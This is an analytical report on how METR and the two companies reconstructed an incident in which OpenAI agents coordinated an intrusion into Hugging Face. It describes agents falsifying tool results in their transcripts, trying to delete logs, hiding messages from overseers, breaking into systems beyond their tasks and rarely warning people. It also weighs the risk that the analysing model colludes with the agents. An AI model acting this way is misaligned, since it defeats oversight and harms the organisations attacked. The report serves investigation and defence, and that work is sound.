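Even a complete set of transcripts may be inaccurate. In one of the 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls, the agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents' early falsification methods changed only what a command returned, but later ones could also hide which command ran.

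Such tests are easy to spot once someone looks, but METR did not notice them until the third visit. An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed the falsified results, and METR found them only by following up some of that search's hits. The search that produced the figure of 96 also missed cases that METR knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board, so METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher. Many more agents considered tampering with their transcripts than succeeded. At least 20 percent clearly considered it in some way, and METR's earlier, looser estimates were around 50 percent.

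A tool result therefore needs supporting evidence. The log may show that a command ran and returned nothing of interest when a different command ran instead. A transcript with one falsified result is still useful. The agents had to prepare the falsification through tool calls that remained visible, so an investigator can often find the point at which the record stops being reliable. Results before that point are still good evidence, but later ones need confirmation from a separate source.

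The agents don't seem to have interfered with their chains of thought in this way. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. In several of the falsified cases, the agent openly celebrated in its reasoning that the trick had worked. An investigator can therefore compare what an agent wrote before and after a tool call with the result in the log. This helped in July because the agents didn't expect a scorer to read their reasoning, but it might not help with an agent that does expect it.

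METR found no case in which an agent had successfully changed an earlier part of its transcript. Many agents tried by editing or deleting log files in their own working environment, but this had no effect because a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts that METR read. Several agents realised this. METR cannot rule out an edit that left no trace, but it argues that a perfect deletion would be much harder than the crude tests it saw, and that it should have found some partly successful attempts as well.

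A similar doubt remains about the board, because OpenAI copied it only on 20 July. An investigator must also consider whether the developer, as well as the agents, could have altered the records. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. The completeness test offers some reassurance, because two separate records agree on what an agent wrote in 93 messages. That agreement would be hard to produce if somebody had rewritten either record on a large scale.

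### Protecting the record

Most of these weaknesses have known remedies, which a developer has to put in place before an incident. The most important is to write the logs where the agent cannot reach them. The July transcripts are useful evidence because the agents could destroy only their local copies, but the falsified tool results came from a part of the system that the agents could access. A second log, kept by the network or by the service that receives the agent's commands, would let an investigator compare what the agent appeared to do with the commands that arrived.

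Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. If the transcript were stored this way, a container reset would add a note to it and leave the earlier activity in place. However, an administrator can usually switch these restrictions off, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The storage therefore has to be on a separate system where no account from the agents' environment has any rights.

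A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If a developer calculates hashes as it secures the records and stores the list elsewhere, anyone can check later that the files are unchanged. METR received most of its transcripts in August, about a month after the attack. With a list of hashes from 20 July, it could have confirmed that nobody had altered them since then. Instead, it had to accept OpenAI's word. But a hash cannot show that a record was true in the first place, because a tool result that was falsified before it was hashed will still match its hash.

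Early snapshots matter because stopping an attack tends to destroy evidence. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew agents had compromised. These steps were necessary, but they put at risk any evidence that nobody had already copied. OpenAI preserved the files that agents had stored with an outside service before removing them. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations.

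Two weeks earlier, on 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had administrator access to the package store. It took the store offline and preserved its storage the same day. Daily copies of the board would have removed the doubt about its later contents, because an investigator could have compared the 13 July and 20 July versions to see whether any messages had disappeared.

Records held by another organization protect against tampering by either the agent or its developer. Hugging Face's records, which OpenAI did not control, contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service that OpenAI had identified. To hide that connection, someone would have had to alter both companies' records. A developer could similarly protect its logs by depositing copies with an outside body, though the logs may contain stolen passwords and personal data. Depositing only hashes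 of the logs avoids exposing this data and still makes later changes detectable.

### Searching old runs for unknown incidents

Investigators at OpenAI in July knew that an incident had taken place, but developers also hold records of incidents that nobody has noticed. *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* quotes a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices say the company often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A look-back search goes through old records to find incidents that staff missed.

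The Hugging Face attack prompted the best-documented example. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests and began searching them for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

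The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500 (own arithmetic). Incidents this rare are very hard to catch by reviewing samples. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10 percent sample would have missed all of them about half the time (own arithmetic). Anthropic acknowledged in August that, apart from some high-risk tests that it monitored, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A developer who wants to find such incidents has to search every transcript, which is feasible only because software can do the first reading.

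Anthropic's first search was incomplete because the AI agents that selected the runs missed the set containing the January break-in. METR's first 285 transcripts had a similar problem. Careful reading of the 141,006 runs Anthropic did collect could not have revealed an incident that was not among them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it had no better basis for trusting the result than Claude's stated belief in it.

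A simple text search might have exposed the error. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in January the model left the test environment by the same route as in one of the three known incidents. Searching all runs for traces of that route might well have found the fourth case in July. Anthropic could also have used a version of METR's completeness test. Network logs record which machines connected to the internet, so staff could have picked connections from those logs at random and checked whether the matching runs were among the 141,006.

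Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. This is a sensible test of a search, but four is a small number. A search that catches only 40 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in forty (own arithmetic), so the result does not rule out a fairly poor search. The staff also knew what these four incidents looked like when they set up the search, so finding them was an easier test than finding a new kind of incident.

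Anthropic separately ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic reports that no model had broken out of the company's own test environments to reach outside resources. The monitors found various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. Such searches are worth repeating regularly because they can find mistakes before they cause harm.

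On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public medical spending got past the access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own account, says the company found this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and test activity in response to the Hugging Face attack. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened files that were not public. Australian officials believe that no personal medical information was involved. The agent had also used three other government websites, which officials described as authorised access to public information.

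METR could not have found this incident, because it happened eight days before the period that OpenAI had set for the review. The Australian government had not found it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect the access. OpenAI found the incident by searching its old records, and without that search it might have stayed unknown.

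OpenAI emailed a public inbox to tell the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and several weeks after OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Besides affecting relations with the government, the delay put evidence at risk. The portal's own logs are the best independent record of what the agent opened, and many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months. A developer that finds an old incident should therefore tell the victim at once to preserve its logs, even if it cannot yet explain what happened.

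Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a developer has not made public. In September, a group called Nightingale Collective reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agents had been using the site to share answers during a web research task, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. The Straits Times reports that the company had chosen not to disclose it until Reuters made it public. The wiki was public, so the group could study the posts without needing anything from OpenAI.

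## Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts that OpenAI gave METR listed each agent's actions in order, but gave only an approximate start and end time for the whole run. That was enough to follow one agent, but over a thousand worked in parallel, and the transcripts didn't show whether one agent posted a stolen password before or after another tried to log in. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover when every action happened, so METR estimated the times itself.

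### Estimating when an action happened

Agents sometimes find out what time it is. An agent may run the command that prints the date, or request a web page and get a reply that includes the time the server sent it. (The agents often got such replies only because they had internet access they were not meant to have.) The transcript contains the result, which ties that action to a real time and makes it an anchor for the actions around it. METR's method has four steps:

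1. Find the anchors. An analysis agent looked for tool calls that return the current time and wrote a script to extract them from every transcript.
2. Check them. Transcripts are full of other dates, such as those in old log files, so the script accepted a time only from the right kind of tool call and its result. It also dropped times that fell outside the run or were out of sequence.
3. Interpolate between anchors. The script counted the transcript entries between two anchors and spread the elapsed time evenly over them.
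4. Estimate the two ends of the run. If at least four nearby anchors fitted a steady pace well, the script extended that pace beyond the first or last anchor. Otherwise it interpolated between the anchor and the run's approximate start or end time.

The early part of a run often had few anchors, so METR sometimes used the creation time of the agent's first message board post as one. It did this if it could match the post to the command that created it and the time agreed with nearby anchors. METR also adjusted the method for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

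For the third step, suppose that entries *a* and *b* are anchors with times *T<sub>a</sub>* and *T<sub>b</sub>*. The estimated time of an entry *n* between them is

*T<sub>a</sub>* + (*n* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*) × (*T<sub>b</sub>* − *T<sub>a</sub>*).

In an invented example, an agent prints the time at entry 100, and it is 10:00:00. At entry 140, a web server's reply gives 10:20:00. Forty steps took twenty minutes, so the method allows 30 seconds for each and puts entry 110 at 10:05:00. That is correct if the agent worked at a steady pace. But if 39 of the steps took ten seconds each and one slow command between entries 104 and 105 took thirteen and a half minutes, entry 110 was written at 10:15:00, ten minutes later than the estimate.

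| Entry | Estimated time | True time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (anchor) | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | None |
| 104 | 10:02:00 | 10:00:40 | 1 min 20 s late |
| 105 | 10:02:30 | 10:14:10 | 11 min 40 s early |
| 110 | 10:05:00 | 10:15:00 | 10 min early |
| 130 | 10:15:00 | 10:18:20 | 3 min 20 s early |
| 140 (anchor) | 10:20:00 | 10:20:00 | None |

If another agent posted a password at 10:10, the estimate would put entry 110 five minutes before the post, when it really came five minutes after. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the agent could not have got the password from the board.

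If both anchors are right, the true time lies between them, so an estimate can't be off by more than the gap between them. An investigator can give each action an earliest and a latest possible time, and treat the order of two actions as certain only if their ranges don't overlap. In the example, entry 110 could have happened at any time from 10:00 to 10:20, so the investigator would know not to rule anything out.

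### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method, METR removed one anchor at a time, estimated its time from the others and compared the estimate with the time in the transcript. Across about 139,000 anchors, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90 percent of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. Roughly 280 estimates were therefore off by more than five minutes (own arithmetic). The largest error was about nine hours and the fifth largest was about 20 minutes. A nine-hour error is possible only if the neighbouring anchors were at least nine hours apart or one of the times was wrong.

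These figures overstate the method's accuracy at a typical action, which is what an investigator needs to know. The test measures accuracy only at anchors, and anchors tend to cluster. If an agent checks the clock every minute for an hour and then works for five hours without checking it, every test case comes from the first hour, where removing an anchor still leaves another one a minute away on each side. The estimates are likely to be much worse for the other five hours, which the test doesn't cover.

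METR also tested only anchors that had another anchor on each side, so the results are of little use for judging the start and end of a run. It acknowledges these weaknesses and says it should have tried removing every anchor in turn. That would have covered more of the difficult cases, but most test cases would still have come from clusters. Removing an hour's worth of anchors at once would be a harder and more realistic test.

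In a second check, METR picked ten anchors and ten actions between anchors, and OpenAI looked up the true times in its own records. The anchors were right to within a few seconds, and the estimates for the other ten actions to within a few minutes. This is better evidence that the anchors are real times than the larger test, which only compared anchors with each other. But with only ten estimates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of large errors runs from zero to 31 percent (own arithmetic), even though none of the ten had a large error. This check also left out the ends of runs. Since OpenAI could look up twenty timestamps, a reviewer in the same position should ask for a few hundred, drawn at random from all the actions in the transcripts.

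METR expects most of its estimated times to be close, but some to be wrong by hours. These errors hardly affect its main findings about timing, which come from hourly counts of hundreds of agents. They matter more for claims about which agent did something first. One of METR's searches found what looked like a falsified tool call that predated the message board. METR now thinks that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not falsified anything. At least three other agents seem to have falsified a tool call shortly before the agent whose method spread across the board. METR isn't sure why other agents didn't adopt their methods, but considers it possible that its estimated times are wrong.

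The order of entries within a single transcript is usually more reliable. One of those three transcripts ends about 22 seconds after the agent's successful trial, and METR infers that the trial probably crashed the agent's system. The 22-second figure is uncertain because it is not much more than the median error and comes from the end of a run, so the better evidence of a crash is that the transcript stops so soon after the trial.

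### Turning 1.2 million entries into files and messages

Entries on the message board had creation times, but most entries were pieces of files, and the investigators could not interpret them until they had put the files back together.

METR and its analysis agents searched for pieces of files using regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given form. The names of pieces from the same file usually began with the same text, followed by a number and often the total, as in "12 of 300". The patterns were deliberately broad, so they also caught many entries that were not pieces of files. For each group of matches, software put the pieces in numerical order, joined their contents, decoded the result and tested whether it was a valid file. A wrong grouping will rarely decode into a working archive, so success is good evidence that the pieces belong together. Where the name stated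 a total, METR compared it with the number of pieces found, and the two nearly always agreed.

| Result | Files or groups | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded into a valid file | 4,489 | 619,366 | 51.6% |
| Clearly a file, but incomplete or damaged | 1,366 | 428,803 | 35.7% |
| Possibly a file, without clear evidence | 918 | 33,271 | 2.8% |
| Single entries that resemble a piece of a file | – | 13,088 | 1.1% |

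METR counted only the first two rows as files, which gives 5,855. The damaged files average 314 pieces each, against 138 for those that decoded (own arithmetic). This is expected, because losing a single piece can ruin a file and longer files have more pieces to lose. Investigators are therefore less likely to be able to read the largest files. METR ran or inspected only a small part of the 4,489 files that decoded.

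When counting activity over time, METR gave each piece a weight of one divided by the number of pieces in its file, so a file split into 300 pieces counted as one event and didn't look like a sudden burst of conversation.

Messages were easier to sort because agents usually began them with a word that showed their purpose, such as ASK, RESULT or HOLD. METR's patterns put them into five categories:

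| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as telling others to wait | 3,854 |
| Automatic logs | 3,146 |

These add up to about 70,700 (own arithmetic), although METR elsewhere counts about 63,000 separate messages and does not explain the difference. Another 81,751 entries, about 7 percent of the total, fitted no category, and most of them looked like pieces of files. METR left them unsorted because looser patterns would have put more entries in the wrong category.

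A pattern can match the form of a message, but often can't identify the circumstances in which an agent sent it. For example, some agents set up "trip-wires", scripts that would post a message when the scorer read a certain file after the agent had submitted its answer. METR's patterns found 351 possible trip-wire messages, but METR thinks most are false positives. Agents often set off their own trip-wires by accident, and the resulting message could look the same as one set off by the scorer.

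### Linking messages to their writers and readers

A chronological list of messages shows what agents said, but not which messages changed what other agents did. To learn this, METR had to identify both the agent that wrote a message and the agents that read it.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long transcript spans several windows. For each window, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol pick the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and summarise them in light of the surrounding text. A message counted as read only if the agent responded to it in some significant way. The model also extracted distinctive names and codes from each message, and software used these to match messages one agent wrote with messages another agent read.

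The resulting database has about 110,000 messages, far more than the board contained. METR thinks the excess is mainly messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, such as ones that were too long. It also estimates that in 2 to 10 percent of cases, the software failed to match a message an agent wrote with the same message when another agent read it, which would count the message twice. These errors make the database a poor source for totals, but it is still useful for tracing how an idea spread. It can't be used to find missing transcripts, because it contains only what agents wrote or read in the transcripts METR had. The completeness test could find them because it started from the board.

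For each reading, the model also rated from 1 to 5 how much the message had changed what the reader did. METR squared these ratings and summed them, so one reading rated 5 counted as much as twenty-five rated 1. By this measure, the most important post was a bundle of code, posted at about 17:00 on 9 July, for substituting altered versions of the programs that agents had to attack. That post would be easy to overlook in a list of 70,000. The ratings are a model's judgement, so they work better as a guide to what to read first than as a measurement of influence.

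### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, by contrast, had real times for events on its own platform but no transcripts to explain them. According to the company's summary in Schneier, its staff identified the commands and test submissions recorded in the agents' logs from the outside server, then matched them to Hugging Face's own logs. They recovered 17,600 actions this way, in some 6,280 clusters, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

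The agents compressed much of what they sent, scrambled it with a key and split it into chunks, so an ordinary text search could not find a stolen password in it. noze reports that a simple scan of the logs found only 25 percent of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after it worked out the scheme and reversed it with the same key. A company that relied on the simple scan would have replaced only a quarter of its exposed passwords and might have thought it had replaced them all.

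Software using an AI model did most of this work. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines after hosted models had refused to help. The model decoded the agents' commands, built the timeline and listed the credentials the agents had touched. Hugging Face's estimate that this took hours instead of days is plausible, although nobody did the work by hand for comparison. Reading 17,600 actions at one minute each would take a person about 37 eight-hour days (own arithmetic), and decoding them would take longer. But Hugging Face gave its estimate on 16 July and published the detailed timeline on 27 July, so the estimate covers only a first account of the attack, and the full account took considerably longer.

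Even a correctly dated log entry may not show that something happened. Fortune reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agents made every destructive request to cloud services with an option that only simulates the result. An investigator who saw a request to delete a server but missed that option would record a deletion that never happened. A timeline needs to include both the request and the response for each important action.

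### Joining the two records

Hugging Face's records show what happened to its systems, and OpenAI's transcripts show what the agents were trying to do. The timeline below takes the agents' side from METR and Hugging Face's side from the accounts in Schneier and noze. All times are UTC, and those marked "about" come from METR.

| Time | Agents' side | Hugging Face's side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | | First recovered action |
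| 9 July, 04:01 | Agents gain control of the outside server during the morning | Agents run commands there with full administrator rights |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | An agent notices a restricted dataset and then asks the board for Hugging Face credentials | |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds two working credentials | A day of light reconnaissance |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent reads files on a Hugging Face server | A malicious dataset exposes passwords and source code |
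| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on a Hugging Face machine | A second flaw lets the agents run code in production |
| 11 July, 19:53 | | Agents take full control of a machine and begin spreading to others |
| 11 July, 22:43 | | A stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment | Recorded actions fall to 3,892 for the day, from 7,677 |
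| 13 July, 14:14 | Some agents notice that their access has gone | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |

The file reading on 11 July appears in both records. Hugging Face's account explains that a data file could point to files on the server itself, and the software that processed it returned their contents. The account also establishes what the agents obtained, including passwords and the source code of the program they were exploiting. METR could not have established from the transcripts alone how serious this exposure was. The transcripts show which agent read the files and what followed, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs. A second agent repeated the trick and posted it on the board, a third dropped its other work and set up a place to organise the attack, and by about 06:00 the number of participants was climbing fast.

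The combined timeline also changes the meaning of some events. Hugging Face's summary describes the outside server as the base for the "entire campaign", starting on 9 July. But the agents ran commands on that server for about four hours before one of them asked for Hugging Face credentials, and METR found that they first used it for online research. So some of the 3,779 actions that Hugging Face recovered for 9 July were probably not aimed at Hugging Face. This also explains why METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Investigators need to agree on what counts as the start before they compare two timelines.

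Activity halved on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut the agents out. The transcripts show that many agents had stopped running. The company might have guessed from its own logs that the intruders had found what they wanted or were trying to stay unnoticed. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The combined times are also useful to defenders. The agents gained administrator access to several clusters about 18 hours after the first file reading (own arithmetic). In that time, according to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts, but nobody connected them while the attack was under way.

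Investigators could link the records much more closely than this. Hugging Face's server logs the time of each request an agent sends, so each one that investigators can match to a transcript becomes another anchor. These anchors would be most useful in the long stretches where an agent never checked the clock. Investigators would first have to check that the two companies' clocks agree by comparing the times of a few events that are unmistakably the same in both records, such as those containing distinctive text. For example, the agents' first command with administrator rights on the outside server printed ZZROOTSTART, which should also appear in the transcript of the agent that sent it.

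A closer match might also explain why the totals work out to so few actions per attacker. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and METR counted about 700 attackers, or about 25 actions each (own arithmetic). Many agents may have helped with research or planning without touching Hugging Face's systems, or the recovered logs may contain only part of the attack, and the totals alone don't show which.

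Investigators could use a third set of records, the public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen data. The security company HiddenLayer, which used these repositories for its own analysis, points out that both companies' accounts are reconstructions from what their logging systems kept. The repositories contain some of the material itself, so investigators can compare what the agents stored with what the logs suggest they took.

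## Using AI models to read the transcripts

METR's three investigators could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used it as a classifier to flag one specified kind of behaviour in every transcript. They also used it as an analysis agent, which searched the evidence with little supervision, often by directing a tree of other agents, and wrote up what it found. Analysis agents did the vast majority of the work behind METR's main results.

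### How a classifier sweep works

A sweep and its follow-up have five steps:

1. The investigators describe a behaviour, such as trying to warn a person about the attack.
2. The model reads every context window of every transcript and lists the most relevant entries, if there are any. For each one, it explains what is happening, assigns a subcategory where one applies, and gives a rating from 1 to 5 for importance, with a reason.
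3. An analysis agent reads the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, including some from each subcategory. It can go back to the transcripts, or have another agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
4. The analysis agent writes one or more reports on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.
5. People read the reports and check samples against the transcripts.

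Suppose investigators have the model search the invoice agent's transcript for invented figures. The model should list the entry in which the agent decides to reuse May's 1,900, explain that the June invoice was missing, and perhaps rate the entry 2. The rating matters because investigators largely rely on it to choose what to read next. If the model wrongly rates a serious entry 1, a person will probably see it only if the random selection in step 3 picks it.

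On the first visit, METR had time to check only 10 to 30 random transcripts for each behaviour. That is enough to learn what most agents did, but a sample of ten has a 35 percent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one transcript in ten, and a sample of thirty has a 4 percent chance (own arithmetic). On the second visit, METR ran eight sweeps over all 285 transcripts it then had. On the third, it added four sweeps and ran all twelve over the full set.

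| Sweep | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Attacking the company, or work clearly meant to help the attack | About 700 agents |
| Other communication | Unsanctioned contact outside the main message board | Several other channels |
| Message deletion | Attempts to delete or change messages on the board | Some attempts, no successes |
| Intermediate targets | Break-ins elsewhere on the way to Hugging Face | No major target except OpenAI, on a quick reading |
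| Joint projects | Large projects shared by many agents | Mostly unread |
| Team structures | Sophisticated teams and coordination | Mostly unread |
| Helping peers | Help that brought an agent's own task no clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Attempts to deceive people | A few fairly weak examples |
| Evading security | Sophisticated evasion of automated checks | Mostly unread for the full set |
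| Transcript tampering | Attempts to falsify or edit transcripts | Many attempts, and at least 96 transcripts with falsified tool calls |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | Plans to fool the scorer through the agent's own reasoning | None found |
| Alerting humans | Considering or trying to warn people | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real |

A sweep can miss what it was designed to find. The early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the sweep for other communication missed the messages that agents hid in the descriptive fields of stored items. METR learned of those messages from the sweep for message deletion. Running several sweeps on related subjects is therefore a useful check, because one sweep may catch an entry that another misses.

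### Two results: attackers and warnings

The figure of about 700 attackers comes from the first sweep. Its definition of taking part was broad enough to include an agent that only searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. METR also notes that some agents may have joined only briefly. This may be one reason Hugging Face recovered so few actions per attacker. It is safer to say that about 700 agents worked on the attack than that they all broke in.

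Other evidence also points to widespread participation. METR separately classified messages by subject and found that, by the afternoon of 11 July, most of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. The two results are not fully independent, because OpenAI models did the classifying in both cases, but the analyses addressed different questions.

The sweep for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, and METR judged that three to six of them were real. That is at most about one transcript in 200 (own arithmetic). None of those agents warned anybody. According to an analysis agent, some considered a warning outside their task and others saw no easy way to send one. One agent that had noticed a serious breach reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that by then the agents had full internet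 access and could have sent an email.

The range of three to six is wide for only ten hits, since a person could look at each one. METR does not explain the range, but some cases are hard to classify. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the warning to the message board instead of to a person. A classifier needs a rule for cases like this, and investigators may not realise this until they have seen the hits.

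Warnings would still be extremely rare even if all ten hits had been real. Missed cases are a bigger risk to this conclusion than false hits. If the sweep caught only half of the real warnings, the true number would be six to twelve, still under 1 percent of the transcripts (own arithmetic). The conclusion would be seriously wrong only if the sweep had missed nearly all of them, which is unlikely for something an agent writes plainly in its reasoning.

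### Errors by the analysis agents

METR reports several mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of the data out of an early draft of a figure. Another described a number of nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An ordinary script can catch both kinds of error by comparing the number of records behind a chart with the number in the source, and by counting whatever is supposed to differ between two datasets. A script can also check that each quotation in a report appears word for word in the transcript, but it can't check whether the agent understood the quotation.

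Errors of interpretation are harder to find. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too *serious*. One reason it gave was that the other agents on the board had approved the change, although they were intruders too and had no authority to approve it. The other was that the agent might have believed the repository's owner had also approved it.

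METR saw no straightforward lie in either account and has no specific evidence that the understatement was intentional. It worries that its report may be too charitable about deception and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. If the summaries were too charitable, the finding most likely to be wrong is that agents rarely tried to deceive people. METR looked for such deception on all three visits, and OpenAI researchers said their own monitoring had found nothing notable so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's work was unfinished. METR's count of falsified tool calls is less exposed to this bias, because an output that does not match its command is hard to interpret charitably.

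Classifiers also had trouble with fine distinctions. METR wanted to chart what the agents were working on, so it had an analysis agent list 56 kinds of work and used a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort the messages. The model could not reliably separate attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly. METR sensibly merged the two categories, because a chart showing them separately would have looked more precise than it was. METR ran this analysis at the last minute and did not check how much surrounding text the model had received with each message.

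The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. As the table shows, METR had little time to use the results of three of the twelve sweeps. A team with six days might do better to run fewer sweeps and leave time to check the results.

Checking became even harder once METR had left OpenAI's offices. METR's report describes KAM1196A, an agent that other agents pressed to run an experiment likely to ruin its own task. Its last quoted reasoning is "We'll honor", meaning that it would keep its promise to run the experiment. METR added this story after leaving, and the analysis agent did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place. The report gives this caveat in a footnote, but Cotra told the story on the podcast without it. Before losing access to the evidence, an investigator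 should make sure that every anecdote in the draft has an exact location in a transcript and a note of what a person has checked.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It had reached a similar view of AI agents' judgement in earlier work. Better prompts helped somewhat. But METR also says investigating this incident in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI, so the realistic alternative was a much narrower review.

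### Greenblatt's account

In a post on X, Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI output. He wrote that analysis agents often gave him reports that were wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. He tried to make the agents set out their arguments and evidence so that he could judge whether the reasoning made sense, and the team checked the most important claims by hand.

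Greenblatt found that analysis agents about as capable as the agents under investigation did not make the incident easy to understand. One reason is that each analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the transcripts at once. To cover more, it had to delegate to other agents, and he suspects that models are not good at getting useful analysis from agents they direct. The difficulty of delegating therefore arose twice, first when the investigators directed the analysis agents and again when those agents directed others.

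The team missed central parts of the story until the third visit, including how the agents' projects fitted together, largely because it had lacked the data. Cotra says that before then the investigators had seen agents telling each other to hold or go ahead, but did not know whether this was real coordination or a kind of play-acting. They could tell only after using the fuller set of transcripts to trace who wrote and read the messages. A better model working on the original 285 transcripts would have lacked the same evidence.

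The writer Robin Sloan objects more generally that telling a model to read documents and answer questions gets you answers to those questions, whereas reading the documents yourself also gives you new questions. METR's experience with the falsified tool calls supports this, because it began searching for them only after coming across some unexpectedly. METR also asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of the agent's claims did not hold up when checked, but it found some real examples of conflict between agents. Such open-ended searches are therefore worth trying, but people still need time to read transcripts without a particular question in mind. METR's investigators read some randomly chosen passages, which is worth doing even when those passages are a tiny share of the whole.

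Greenblatt also thinks that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI tools are getting better at explaining them. This is an experienced investigator's judgement, and one investigation cannot establish a trend, but he gives specific reasons to expect harder cases. The July agents reasoned in ordinary language, while future models may do much of their reasoning in internal numerical states that nobody can read directly. A sweep like METR's would be of little use on such reasoning. Future incidents may also involve many more agents, or agents much more capable than people.

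### The conflict of interest in using GPT-5.6 Sol

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack, but the same model had also run a small share of the agents in it. The internal research model that ran the rest may have been closely related to Sol. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, reads OpenAI's report as suggesting that the internal model was a version of Sol trained to be more persistent.

This creates two risks. First, the model may find the agents' reasoning natural because it would reason in much the same way, and so fail to notice what is wrong with it. That would produce the kind of sympathetic summary METR saw, although a model with no connection to the incident might write one too. Second, the model could deliberately hide evidence. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and METR suggests that reading about this might make it more inclined to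 collude. METR noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have caught one. Cotra says the method was "completely not robust" to a model trying to hide the most worrying material from the investigators. She does not think Sol was doing so, and Greenblatt says they had no strong reason to expect sabotage.

A second model from another developer would help with both risks, because it would be less likely to share Sol's tendencies and would have taken no part in the attack. If both models read everything, investigators could concentrate on the entries where the models disagree. Two models that each catch 80 percent of real cases would together catch 96 percent if their misses are unrelated, but still only 80 percent if they miss the same cases (own arithmetic).

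Much of what went wrong at OpenAI would probably affect both models. METR thinks its sweep missed some falsified tool calls mainly because they were complex and happened in background processes that were hard to follow, and another model may well find them hard too. A second model would read the same transcripts, with the same gaps and falsified results, and might be swayed by the same persuasive reasoning. If the investigators' definition of the behaviour is vague, two models may agree on a wrong answer. Models from different companies might also collude, though this seems less likely than collusion between copies of the same model.

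OpenAI would probably refuse to send full transcripts to a competitor's servers, since it restricted even the quoting of its agents' reasoning. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could do the second reading on OpenAI's own machines. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but it could still check a random sample of the entries that Sol had dismissed.

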